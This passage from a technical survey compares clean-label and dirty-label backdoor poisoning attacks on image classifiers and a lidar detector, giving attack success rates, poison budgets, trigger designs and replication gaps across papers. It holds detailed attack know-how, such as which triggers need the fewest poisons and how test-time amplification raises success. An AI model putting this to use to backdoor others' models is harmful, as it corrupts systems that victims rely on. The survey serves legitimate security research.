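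Restricting the pattern to brightness, so that the three colour channels match, matters just as much. Yang and colleagues also estimated Σ from all 50,000 training images and searched numerically for the best pattern. With the restriction, the search produced a slightly irregular checkerboard with an ASR of 93.48%. When the channels could differ, the ASR was only 10.23%, so the objective works well only when this restriction is added to it.

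Two other experiments also suggest that fine alternating detail makes triggers more effective. Wu and colleagues found that clean-label patches with alternating black and white pixels had a much higher ASR than patches of a single colour. When Zeng and colleagues restricted the Narcissus trigger to smooth patterns, it reached an ASR of 90.30% on CIFAR-10 with 400 poisons, compared with 97.36% with only 25 poisons and no restriction.

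#### The budget

Checkerboard needed very few poisons on every dataset but one. The last column averages over all target classes for CIFAR-10 and CelebA-8, and over ten target classes each for CIFAR-100 and IN-100. CelebA-8 is a set of face photographs sorted into eight classes.

| Dataset | ε | m | m/N_t | ASR, first target class | ASR, average over targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.72% | 93.04% |
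| CIFAR-100 | 10/255 | 50 | 10% | 96.39% | 97.60% |
| CelebA-8 | 10/255 | 20 | 0.04% | 100% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 16/255 | 520 | 40% | 83.76% | 82.92% |

All of these results are for all-to-one attacks with the same trigger strength in training and at test time, and each is a mean over five runs. Even the worst target class had an ASR of 90.35% on CIFAR-10 and 79.25% on IN-100.

A single poison on CIFAR-10 raises the ASR to 74.41%, from 5.20% on a clean model. This poison differs from an ordinary image by at most 10/255 per pixel, whereas the one in Peinemann and colleagues' proof is enormous. Neither that proof nor the separability objective explains why one such image has such a large effect.

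IN-100 is much harder to attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its larger images and richer textures, which make the pattern stand out less. They likewise suggest that the attack does so well on faces because portraits have smooth backgrounds.

The low budgets also depend on preserving the finest detail in the image. In a test on CIFAR-10, moderately blurring the inputs reduced ASR to nearly zero. A victim who resizes or heavily compresses images before training might therefore be harder to attack with this pattern.

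Checkerboard is also fast. Yang and colleagues created the poisons in under 0.1 seconds on every dataset, while attacks that train a surrogate or optimize a trigger generally took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds.

### Laser scans and generated images

In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) extended the Narcissus method from photographs to a self-driving car's three-dimensional laser scans, attacking detectors that find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The target class is "car". The trigger is a cluster of 250 points, which the attacker adds to scans of cars during training and to scans of pedestrians and cyclists at test time.

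The steps follow Narcissus closely. The attacker trains a surrogate on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and fine-tunes it on cars from KITTI, the dataset the victim uses. The attacker then moves the points until the surrogate classifies them as a car with high confidence. Many detectors sort points into a grid first, which blocks this kind of optimization, so Parsons and Li chose a surrogate that works directly on the points. Against PointPillars, a grid-based detector, the trigger caused misclassification 73% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

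This is lower than the 97.36% that Narcissus reached with 0.05% of CIFAR-10, but the two aren't directly comparable because the detector has to locate each of the many objects in a scan as well as classify it. Parsons and Li also inserted the points digitally, so their results don't show whether a physical object would work.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) considers trainers who add generated images to their datasets. The attacker poisons some of the generated images of the target class. The paper defines the poisoning rate as the share of all target-class images, original and generated, that are poisoned. Adding generated images also raises the limit on how much data a clean-label attack can poison.

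### What the attacker needs besides the target class

| Attack | Besides target-class images, the attacker needs | Example | m | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barni and colleagues, ramp | Nothing | MNIST, target digit 9 | 2,400 | 91% |
| Zeng and colleagues, optimized noise | Public images from a similar domain | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 97.36% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, patch on unusual images | A pretrained model | CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.24% |
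| Yang and colleagues, checkerboard | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 95.72% |
| Parsons and Li, cluster of points | Public driving scans | KITTI | 0.5% (count not stated) | 73% |

Using a pretrained model is an indirect way of using auxiliary data, because the model was trained on a large collection of images. It helps more when those images resemble the victim's. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on PubFig by poisoning half of one person's 322 training images with the wave. ASR was 29.31% when they chose the images to poison at random, 40.37% when they chose them using a network trained to recognise ImageNet's object classes, and 62.09% when they used VICReg, whose features are less tied to those classes. On CIFAR-10, whose objects are closer to ImageNet's, the network trained with labels was slightly better than VICReg.

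These results also show how much the trigger matters for faces. Zeng and colleagues reached an ASR of 99.89% with three images on a different selection of people from PubFig, while 161 carefully chosen images with a wave trigger reached 62.09%.

Most of these experiments also give the attacker the whole target class, which on CIFAR-10 means 5,000 images. An attacker with only part of the class has fewer unusual images to choose from. When Nguyen and colleagues limited the attacker to 1,000 of the 5,000, selection still raised the wave's ASR from 45.27% to 68.92%, compared with 76.35% for an attacker with the full class. Narcissus uses the attacker's images to fine-tune the surrogate and optimize the trigger, so an attacker with fewer images might also get a weaker trigger. Checkerboard avoids this problem because the attacker needs only the images that will carry the pattern.

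## Dirty and clean labels compared in the same experiment

Some clean-label attacks reach an ASR above 90% on CIFAR-10 with 20 or 25 images, about as few as a plain dirty-label patch needs. But most of these results come from separate papers that use different networks, triggers and training settings. A few image studies have tested both kinds of attack under one protocol. Their results help show how much harder an attack becomes with correct labels when the trigger stays the same and, separately, whether a carefully designed clean-label trigger can outperform an arbitrary dirty-label one.

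### The same trigger with false and correct labels

Zeng and colleagues tested two ordinary triggers, a patch and a blended picture, with both dirty and clean labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset, used the same number of poisoned examples for every attack, and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the ASRs. The attacks by Saha and colleagues and Souri and colleagues are one-to-one, so their figures cover a single source class.

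| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | PubFig, 3 poisons | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | 0.44% | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Patch | False | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Patch | Correct | 2.60% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| Blended picture | False | 77.99% | 30.17% | 0.47% |
| Blended picture | Correct | 1.40% | 1.55% | 0.52% |
| Turner and colleagues | Correct | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
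| Saha and colleagues | Correct | 4.87% | 0.00% | 2.51% |
| Souri and colleagues | Correct | 6.00% | 0.00% | 4.00% |
| Narcissus | Correct | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |

These figures are from the 2022 preprint. The abstract of the 2023 conference version gives the same headline budget, 0.05% of the training set.

On CIFAR-10, switching from false to correct labels, with the same trigger and number of poisoned images, lowered the attack success rate by 86 percentage points for the patch and 77 for the blended picture. Both clean-label versions did little better than no poisoning.

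The other two datasets provide much less evidence about the effect of labels, because most of the dirty-label attacks failed there too. Only the blended-picture attack on PubFig worked well enough with false labels to allow a useful comparison. The older clean-label attacks were also run with far fewer poisoned examples than their designers used.

### Working out a budget ratio

With correct labels, as mentioned earlier, the patch passed an ASR of 90% on CIFAR-10 only at about 3,500 poisons. With false labels it reached 88.12% with 25, so the ratio is roughly

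3,500 / 25 = 140.

This ratio is probably an overestimate, because the dirty-label attack would need slightly more than 25 images to reach an ASR of 90%, and the clean-label attack may have passed 90% with somewhat fewer than 3,500. If the true counts were 35 and 3,000, for example, the ratio would be 86. Turner and colleagues' results imply a ratio above 16 at an ASR of 50% for most target classes, which is compatible with either figure.

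The estimate is also close to the maximum for a clean-label attack, which can poison only the 5,000 images in the target class. This limits the measurable ratio here to 200 (5,000/25). On a dataset with 500 images per class, the patch would probably never reach 90% with correct labels.

At 3,500 poisons, target-class accuracy dropped to about 85% while every other class stayed above 89%, so a victim who checked each class separately could notice the drop. If the attacker has to leave the target class's accuracy intact, 3,500 poisons is too many, and this trigger has no ratio at an ASR of 90%.

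### Changing the trigger as well as the labels

Narcissus had a higher ASR than the falsely labelled patch on all three datasets. Taken at face value, this puts the budget ratio below 1 on CIFAR-10, because Narcissus would need fewer than 25 poisons to match the patch's 88.12%. But this comparison changes the trigger and the labels at the same time. The approximate number of poisons needed for an ASR of about 90% on CIFAR-10 is:

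| Trigger | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 25 | 3,500 |
| Narcissus noise | Not in the comparison | 25 or fewer |

With correct labels, the better trigger reduced the number of poisoned images needed by a factor of at least 140, which offset the entire increase caused by using correct labels. The missing result for false labels with an optimized trigger matters because an attacker could use that combination too. If the Narcissus noise needed only five falsely labelled images, correct labels would still require up to five times as many poisoned images with that trigger.

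The attacks also differ in how strong the trigger is. The patch replaces pixels, and the blended picture changes them by up to 51/255. Each is as strong in training as at test time. Narcissus changes each pixel the least at test time of the attacks compared, by up to 48/255, but that is after its trigger has been amplified threefold. In face-recognition experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2017, amplifying a blended trigger at test time reduced the amount of poisoned data a dirty-label attack needed by at least 90%. A dirty-label attacker who could also amplify the blended picture might therefore have done better than 77.99%.

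The size of Narcissus's lead on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain, because it is only nine points and the ASR ranged from about 84% to 97% depending on how long Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the surrogate. On Tiny-ImageNet the lead is far too large for this to matter. The paper calls Narcissus 50 times more effective there, but this compares its ASR of 85.81% with another attack's 1.72%. It doesn't mean the other attack would need 50 times as many poisons.

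In another experiment in the same paper, the dirty-label attacker had a better trigger. Zeng and colleagues restricted Narcissus to smooth patterns without fine detail and compared it with an earlier trigger optimized under the same restriction. Each attack poisoned 0.8% of CIFAR-10, or 400 images.

| Trigger | Labels | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | 0.44% | 95.59% | 93.60% |
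| Earlier smooth trigger | False | 90.13% | 95.10% | 93.50% |
| Earlier smooth trigger | Correct | 12.71% | 94.70% | 91.30% |
| Smooth Narcissus | Correct | 90.30% | 93.16% | 91.30% |

With the trigger held fixed, correct labels again lowered ASR sharply, this time by 77 points. Narcissus made up for that loss but gained almost nothing beyond it, so the ratio between the two successful attacks is about 1. It also lowered clean accuracy by about two points more than the dirty-label attack did. Its large lead in the main comparison therefore seems to be due in large part to the weakness of the plain triggers.

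### The same comparison on three networks

*Hide in Plain Sight* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a clean-label backdoor to find out whether a company had trained a model on someone's pictures without permission. The owner adds a trigger to some of the pictures before publishing them. If the company's model later responds to the trigger, the company probably trained it on those pictures.

They optimized the trigger on a surrogate model trained with separate data from the same source. Their attack is one-to-one, with a perturbation bound of 16/255 in training and a stronger trigger at test time. They compared it with a patch under both dirty and clean labels, poisoning 0.1% of the data each time. Because they trained on half of each dataset, this came to 25 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 50 for Tiny-ImageNet.

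| Dataset | Network | Patch, correct labels | Patch, false labels | Optimized trigger, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2.18% | 55.54% | 60.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 2.98% | 7.28% | 82.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 1.51% | 4.62% | 55.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.65% | 2.11% | 69.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 1.09% | 3.14% | 75.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 0.51% | 1.02% | 64.24% |
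| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.27% | 78.47% | 82.65% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.42% | 48.34% | 57.39% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.31% | 1.26% | 62.35% |

The correctly labelled patch failed in every setting, while the falsely labelled patch's success depended heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, the falsely labelled patch's ASR was 55.54% on a ResNet-18 but 7.28% on a VGG16. The correctly labelled patch's ASR was only four points lower on the VGG16 because 25 poisons were too few for either version to work.

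The optimized clean-label trigger beat the falsely labelled patch in all nine cases. It led by 50 to 75 points in the six cases where the patch failed, but by only 4 to 9 points in the three where the patch worked, even with the advantage of a stronger trigger at test time. As with the smooth triggers, the clean-label attack at least matched a working dirty-label attack but did not greatly exceed it.

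The paper describes the rise from 7.28% to 82.29% as an improvement in clean-label attacks, but 7.28% is the result for the falsely labelled patch. The error margins for *Sleeper Agent*, which the paper also tested, are identical on all three networks, which suggests a copying mistake.

### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shared code base because researchers were testing attacks in such different ways that their results were hard to compare. It originally included eight attacks, of which two were clean-label, the adversarial attack of Turner and colleagues and the SIG wave. The 2024 version has 20 attacks and lists five as clean-label. Both versions poison 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set.

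For the two plain dirty-label triggers on CIFAR-10, the *BackdoorBench* supplement gives these ASRs:

| m/N | m | Patch | Blended picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.23% | 56.11% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50.06% | 93.30% |
| 1% | 500 | 74.73% | 94.88% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 88.74% | 99.62% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 95.03% | 99.92% |

By linear interpolation, the patch needs about 3,000 images to reach an ASR of 90%, and the blended picture needs about 230. Both attacks use false labels, so the 13-fold difference comes from the arbitrary choice of trigger. A comparison of clean-label and dirty-label attacks could therefore give very different results depending on which of these triggers the dirty-label attack used.

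The patch attack in *BackdoorBench* also used about a hundred times as many poisoned images as Zeng and colleagues needed for nearly the same ASR. Among other differences, they trained for twice as long and used random crops and flips, which *BackdoorBench* left out. Dividing their 3,500 correctly labelled images by the 3,000 falsely labelled ones in *BackdoorBench* would give a meaningless ratio of 1.2 instead of 140.

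The maximum poison rate for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 is 10%, which requires poisoning every image in the target class. The table below shows the results at that rate. The result for the wave on the first network comes from *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), which used *BackdoorBench*'s default settings.

| Network | Attack | Labels | ASR | Clean accuracy |
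|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | None | – | – | 93.90% |
| PreAct-ResNet18 | Patch | False | 95.03% | 91.32% |
| PreAct-ResNet18 | Blended picture | False | 99.92% | 93.47% |
| PreAct-ResNet18 | Wave | Correct | 98.27% | 84.48% |
| Vision transformer | None | – | – | 96.56% |
| Vision transformer | Patch | False | 94.11% | 94.58% |
| Vision transformer | Blended picture | False | 99.72% | 96.47% |
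| Vision transformer | Turner and colleagues | Correct | 99.84% | 86.87% |
| Vision transformer | Wave | Correct | 92.60% | 87.01% |

The two kinds of attack had similar ASRs, but every clean-label attack also lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 10 points. The target class makes up 10% of the test images, so the models had evidently stopped recognising almost all images of that class, as in the experiment where Turner and colleagues poisoned every target-class image. These attacks would be of little use against a victim who checks accuracy.

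Some clean-label triggers can't reach an ASR of 90% in this setup even when every target-class image is poisoned. In the supplement's tests on the PreAct-ResNet18, a wave that repeats once across the image had an ASR of 48.31%, compared with 83.22% for two repetitions and 97.18% for five. Trigger design also matters with false labels. At the same poisoning rate, a single white pixel had an ASR of 64.61%, compared with 97.87% for a 5×5 patch.

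*BackdoorBench* uses the attack settings that the original papers recommended, or settings found by searching for values that reproduced the published results. It keeps these fixed instead of giving each attack its best possible settings. This makes the training conditions equal, but an attack whose inventors tuned it more carefully keeps that advantage.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports how accurately a ResNet-9 classified triggered CIFAR-10 images, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. A dirty-label attack at a rate of 1.5% lowered that accuracy to 49.57%, while a clean-label attack without adversarial changes needed a rate of 10% to lower it to 52.08%. The 10% is probably a share of the target class, or 500 images, because altering 10% of the whole dataset would have poisoned the entire class, and accuracy on clean images should then have dropped sharply. It was 87.02%, slightly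 higher than in the dirty-label experiments. If the 1.5% is a share of the whole dataset, the dirty-label attack used 750 images, more than the clean-label attack. If both rates instead have the same denominator, the clean-label attack used about 7 times as many images as the dirty-label attack.

### One optimized trigger with both kinds of label

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) came closest to comparing dirty and clean labels on equal terms in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*. They optimized the trigger in the same way for both kinds of label and also tested a patch with both.

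The attacker first trains a surrogate model on the clean dataset, then uses it to find a small change to any image that makes the surrogate more confident in a chosen class. The change is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. In the dirty-label version, the attacker changes an image of a frog to raise the surrogate's confidence in "bird" and labels it "bird". In the clean-label version, the attacker changes an image of a bird in the same way and keeps its label. At test time, the attacker computes a new change for each image.

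This attack, unlike the earlier ones, lets the attacker choose any class as the target at test time. The poisons are therefore spread over all the classes, and the size of one class no longer limits their total number. For example, a clean-label attacker can poison half of the dataset by altering half of every class. ASR is averaged over all target classes. SVHN, one of the four datasets, contains photographs of house numbers.

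| Dataset | Trigger | False labels, 1% | False labels, 10% | Correct labels, 10% | Correct labels, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Patch | 99.32% | 100% | 46.28% | 86.72% |
| SVHN | Optimized | 93.13% | 98.89% | 86.83% | 87.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 94.71% | 99.60% | 10.84% | 23.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimized | 98.53% | 99.92% | 92.22% | 96.68% |
| GTSRB | Patch | 23.60% | 94.25% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
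| GTSRB | Optimized | 85.48% | 95.12% | 39.83% | 42.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Patch | 0.23% | 5.03% | 0.83% | 9.52% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Optimized | 22.23% | 63.52% | 24.01% | 55.57% |

At a poison rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, optimizing the trigger reduced the gap in ASR between false and correct labels from 89 points to 8, but the labels still greatly affected how much poisoned data the attack needed. With the optimized trigger, poisoning 1% of the data with false labels worked better than poisoning 50% with correct ones on CIFAR-10, SVHN and GTSRB. Reaching an ASR of 97% on CIFAR-10 would therefore take more than 50 times as much poisoned data with correct labels as with false ones.

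On Tiny-ImageNet the ratio was lower, at least for a weak attack. False labels gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 22.23% at a poisoning rate of 1%. The clean-label attack needed a poisoning rate of at most 10% to match that, so the ratio was at most 10. At an ASR of 60%, the ratio was above 5.

Adding more correctly labelled poisons sometimes raised ASR very little. Going from 10% to 50% increased it by about one point on SVHN and three on GTSRB. This resembles the limit in the simple linear model discussed earlier, where correctly labelled poisons stop changing the model once it predicts their labels correctly.

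The dirty-label attack also outperformed the clean-label attack when the surrogate differed from the victim's network. Huang and colleagues tried four networks in each role on CIFAR-10. Across the 16 combinations, ASR ranged from 87.32% to 99.15% with false labels and a poisoning rate of 1%, and from 60.37% to 95.63% with correct labels and a rate of 10%. The dirty-label attack had the higher ASR in every combination.

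The main weakness of this evidence is that the optimized trigger often works without any poisoning. Its ASR was about 75% on a clean CIFAR-10 model with the same architecture as the surrogate. The poisons only had to add the remaining quarter of cases, so the ratio above 50 applies to improving an attack that already mostly works. The ratio could be different for planting a backdoor from nothing. The patch had an ASR of only 0.52% on a clean model and its ratio on CIFAR-10 was also above 50, but the patch isn't optimized.

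Using the same method for both kinds of label may also leave one attack weaker than it could be. For example, poisoning images that are hard to recognise helps a clean-label attacker. But when the 2024 version of *BackdoorBench* tested four dirty-label attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%, choosing the images whose true class a clean model was least sure of generally worked worse than choosing at random. A fair comparison would let each attacker choose the trigger and images that suit their labels, keep the data, perturbation bound and test-time amplification the same, and measure how many poisons each needs for the same ASR. No published image study appears to have done this.

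## What happens when the same attack is tested in a different setup

Comparing a clean-label attack from one paper with a dirty-label attack from another assumes that each would do about as well in the other's experiment. Researchers who re-ran published attacks have often found otherwise. With the same number of poisons, changing the trigger's strength or the victim's training can take an attack from almost certain success to almost none. In some cases, the papers don't explain why the results differ.

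### Three groups test Narcissus

Narcissus, the optimized-noise attack, has the most puzzling results. Zeng and colleagues, who designed it, reported an attack success rate of 97.36% on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images. Nguyen and colleagues re-ran it for *Wicked Oddities*, and Yang and colleagues did so to compare it with their checkerboard trigger. All three groups attacked a ResNet-18 and chose the images to poison at random.

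| Test | m | ε | γ | Target class | Epochs | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 3 | Bird | 200 | 97.36% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 25 | Not stated | Not stated | Airplane | 300 | 56.16% |
| Yang and colleagues, published settings | 500 | As published | As published | Airplane | 100 | 50.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, weaker trigger | 20 | 10/255 | 1 | Airplane | 100 | 0.53% |
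| Yang and colleagues, weaker trigger | 20 | 10/255 | 1.5 | Airplane | 100 | 0.97% |

The last two tests used a weaker trigger in training than the original did, and at test time the trigger changed each pixel by at most 10 or 15 out of 255, compared with 48 in the original. We would expect these differences to lower the ASR.

But the weaker trigger doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Zeng and colleagues still measured an ASR of about 31% with 25 poisons when they limited the perturbation to 2/255. If they amplified that trigger threefold as usual, it reached only 6/255 at test time. Yang and colleagues used a stronger trigger than this both in training and at test time, with nearly as many poisons, and it had no visible effect. Their poisoned model misclassified 4.75% of ordinary test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they alone would put 0.53%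 of images in the target class, which matches the ASR they measured.

The result of 56.16% is harder to explain by known differences. Nguyen and colleagues say they ran the original attack unmodified, so they probably used the original ε and γ. With ε at 16/255, none of the changes that Zeng and colleagues made to the surrogate or the optimization lowered ASR that far. ASR was still 70.63% when they optimized the trigger for only 150 steps on a surrogate trained without any bird images. The lowest ASR when the surrogate and the victim had different architectures was 82.05%.

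One possible cause is the target class. Both re-runs targeted airplanes, while the original targeted birds. Narcissus computes its trigger from images of the target class, so some classes may give better triggers than others. Zeng and colleagues tested only one target class per dataset. Luck in choosing the 25 images is a less likely cause. ASR ranged from 13.06% for the easiest images to 89.65% for the hardest, but a random draw from 5,000 will rarely consist mostly of either kind, and 56.16% is an average of three runs.

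Another test by Nguyen and colleagues also makes a coding error seem less likely. On Tiny-ImageNet, they measured an ASR of 90.40% for Narcissus with randomly chosen images, above the 85.81% that Zeng and colleagues reported with 50 poisoned images. Nguyen and colleagues don't say how many poisoned images they used in this test, so the number may differ, but their version of the attack clearly can work.

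The results of the two re-runs also differ from each other. Yang and colleagues used 20 times as many poisons as Nguyen and colleagues to reach a similar ASR. Nguyen and colleagues trained for three times as long, which gives the model more chances to learn from each poison, but that difference is much smaller than the 20-fold difference in poisons.

These differences are large enough to reverse the comparison with false labels. Zeng and colleagues measured 88.12% for a falsely labelled patch with 25 poisons. Narcissus beats that at 97.36%, which puts the budget ratio below 1, but falls well short of it at 56.16%, which puts the ratio above 1. Neither group of re-testers also ran the falsely labelled patch in the same setup, so we can't tell which ratio is right for airplanes.

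### Other attacks that Yang and colleagues re-ran

The wave trigger of Barni and colleagues also gives conflicting results. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues measured an ASR of 60.54%, while Yang and colleagues measured 92.5%. Both groups attacked a ResNet-18 with airplanes as the target class. Nguyen and colleagues reached only 78.45% even with 1,000 randomly chosen images, so by their results an ASR of 92.5% would take more than twice the 500 poisons that Yang and colleagues used.

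Some of this gap may come from differences in the wave. Nguyen and colleagues used a wave that repeats six times across the image with a strength of 20 out of 255. Yang and colleagues say they used the published setting for CIFAR-10 but don't specify it, and Barni and colleagues tested only digits and traffic signs. The number of repeats and the test-time strength can each change this attack's ASR by tens of points, as *BackdoorBench* and the original experiments showed. The groups also used different starting learning rates, 0.01 and 0.1. Nobody has published a test that separates these possible causes.

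Yang and colleagues re-ran nine earlier clean-label attacks in all. In one comparison, they gave each attack 500 poisons and its published settings. In the other, they gave every attack 20 poisons and, where applicable, a perturbation bound of 10/255.

| Attack | Designers' result on CIFAR-10 | Re-run, 500 poisons, published settings | Re-run, 20 poisons, γ = 1 | Re-run, 20 poisons, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
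| Turner and colleagues | Nearly 100% for many targets with 300 poisons | 23.12% | 0.57% | 0.52% |
| Barni and colleagues, wave | None | 92.5% | 0.36% | 0.37% |
| Souri and colleagues (one-to-one) | 85.27% with 500 | 61.3% | 0.70% | 0.73% |
| Narcissus | 97.36% with 25 | 50.1% | 0.53% | 0.97% |
| Yu and colleagues | 93% with 500 | 93.1% | 10.18% | 11.67% |
| Huynh and colleagues | 97.73% with 2,500 | 92.18% | 6.08% | 23.17% |
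| Checkerboard | 95.72% with 20 | 100% | 95.72% | 99.76% |

Two of the re-runs with 500 poisons fit the original results well. The attack by Yu and colleagues had almost exactly the same ASR as before, and the one by Huynh and colleagues did slightly worse with a fifth as many poisons. The lower figure for Souri and colleagues may be due to the choice of classes. They averaged over randomly chosen pairs of classes and found that results varied widely between pairs, while Yang and colleagues tested only one pair, automobiles misclassified as airplanes.

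Yang and colleagues got a much lower result for Turner and colleagues' attack than originally reported, even with more poisoned examples. Turner and colleagues' final version needs a copy of the trigger in all four corners and a much stronger trigger at test time. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they used either, so we can't tell whether the attack failed to replicate or they tested a weaker version.

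The checkerboard leads by a wide margin in the comparison with 20 poisons. Every attack had the same number of poisons and, with two exceptions noted in the paper, the same limits. But Yang and colleagues chose the budget of 20 poisons at 10/255 for their own attack, and most of the others were designed for larger budgets. They did help the other attacks by giving them a surrogate with the victim's architecture. Even so, the attack by Huynh and colleagues seems to have been close to working, because amplifying its trigger by half nearly quadrupled its ASR. On IN-100, with 520 poisons at 16/255, it reached 57.68% without amplification and 85.43% with it, compared with 83.76% and 98.14% for the checkerboard.

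A near-zero result at one budget therefore doesn't show that an attack needs many times more poisons. The wave's success rate rose from 0.36% to 92.5% between the two comparisons, but the number of poisons rose 25-fold and the trigger settings may also have changed, so the results don't show how many poisons it needs to start working. The checkerboard's 95.72% comes from that attack's designers, just as the 97.36% for Narcissus came from its own.

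### Changing one setting at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested attacks more systematically in a benchmark whose final version appeared in 2021. They reproduced several attacks in roughly their original setups, changed one part of each setup at a time, and then tested all the attacks under the same conditions. Two of the attacks use a trigger: the one by Turner and colleagues, taken from a 2018 version of that work, and the hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues.

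They count success differently from most of the papers discussed so far. In each trial they choose one test image and one target class at random, create the poisons, train the victim, and check whether the model assigns that image, with the trigger added, to the target class. The success rate is the share of trials, usually out of 100, in which it does. An ordinary ASR is measured on thousands of test images with one or a few models.

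The two measures should agree when averaged over many trials, if the images and classes are drawn in the same way. Counting by trials covers many classes and many separately trained models, but it is much less precise. A success rate of 86% from 100 trials has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Also, a 50% success rate could mean that the attack works on every image in half of the models or on half of the images in every model.

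With 500 poisons, the attack by Turner and colleagues succeeded 86% of the time in its own setup and 1% of the time in the common benchmark. The 1% comes from 300 trials, 100 on each of three victim networks, where the attack succeeded zero, one and two times. With three successes in total, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 3%, so counting successes over only 300 trials can't explain the drop from 86%.

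The single changes show where it came from:

| Change to the attack's own setup | Turner and colleagues, 500 poisons | Saha and colleagues, 800 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 69% |
| Data augmentation and normalization | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% | 18% |
| ε of 8/255 | 10% | 59% |
| Victim pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 2% | 25% |
| Trigger patch of 5×5 pixels | 97% | 33% |
| Patch design taken from the other attack | 2% | 51% |

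Either augmentation or a smaller ε alone removed most of the success of Turner and colleagues' attack, and the benchmark uses both. Its patch is also 5×5 pixels instead of 3×3, which should have helped the attack, but not nearly enough to make up for the other changes.

The effect of augmentation is to be expected. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced a version of the attack with a single patch in the lower right-hand corner. Turner and colleagues had already replaced that patch with four because flips and crops defeated it. The 1% result therefore applies to the attack before this improvement.

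Reducing ε, the limit on how much the attacker may change the image, from 16/255 to 8/255 probably had such a large effect because it weakens both the adversarial change that makes the image hard to recognise and the trigger that the model is supposed to learn. In the original attack, the trigger doesn't count towards the limit, but Schwarzschild and colleagues apply the limit to the finished poison, including the trigger.

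For the hidden-trigger attack, changing the victim's network mattered far more than halving ε. This fits its design, in which the attacker matches the features of one particular pretrained network. (The paper gives the original ε for this attack as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another, so the 10-point fall for a smaller ε may be partly or wholly chance.)

The patch design had a surprisingly large effect. In the attack by Turner and colleagues, replacing the 3×3-pixel black-and-white trigger with the other attack's coloured patch, shrunk to the same size, lowered the success rate from 86% to 2%. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a systematic study of triggers in image classification, also treat a trigger's size, position and colour as main parameters of an attack, alongside the poisoning rate. Attacks that two papers both describe as using "a patch" may therefore need very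 different amounts of poisoned data.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also conclude that models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimization method for image networks, are harder to poison than those trained with a variant called Adam. Their evidence comes mainly from two attacks without triggers, which try to make the model misclassify one particular image. With augmentation used under both optimizers, switching from Adam to SGD lowered one attack's success rate from 37% to 12% but raised the other's from 42% to 51%, a difference that could be chance. The attack by Turner and colleagues used SGD from the start, so the optimizer did not contribute to its fall to 1%.

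Later attacks have dealt with the main objection raised in the benchmark paper. The Narcissus and checkerboard results come from victims trained from scratch with standard augmentation, and most come from a ResNet-18. The benchmark also contains no dirty-label attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from correct labels. A falsely labelled patch in one corner, limited to 8/255 in training, might have failed too.

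### Trigger strength in training and at test time

Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the checkerboard trigger separately in training and at test time. Here are the results they report:

| Dataset | m | Strength in training | Strength at test time | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 37.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 4/255 | 10/255 | 95.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 95.72% |
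| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 74.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 95.87% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 12/255 | 12/255 | 50.34% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 12/255 | 24/255 | 89.21% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 83.76% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 98.14% |
| IN-100 | 460 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 59.23% |
| IN-100 | 460 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 74.18% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) depended almost entirely on the trigger's strength at test time. With 20 poisons and a test-time strength of 10/255, ASR was the same whether the training trigger had a strength of 4/255 or 10/255. An attacker could therefore make the poisons much harder to see without needing more of them, as long as nothing limits the trigger's strength at test time.

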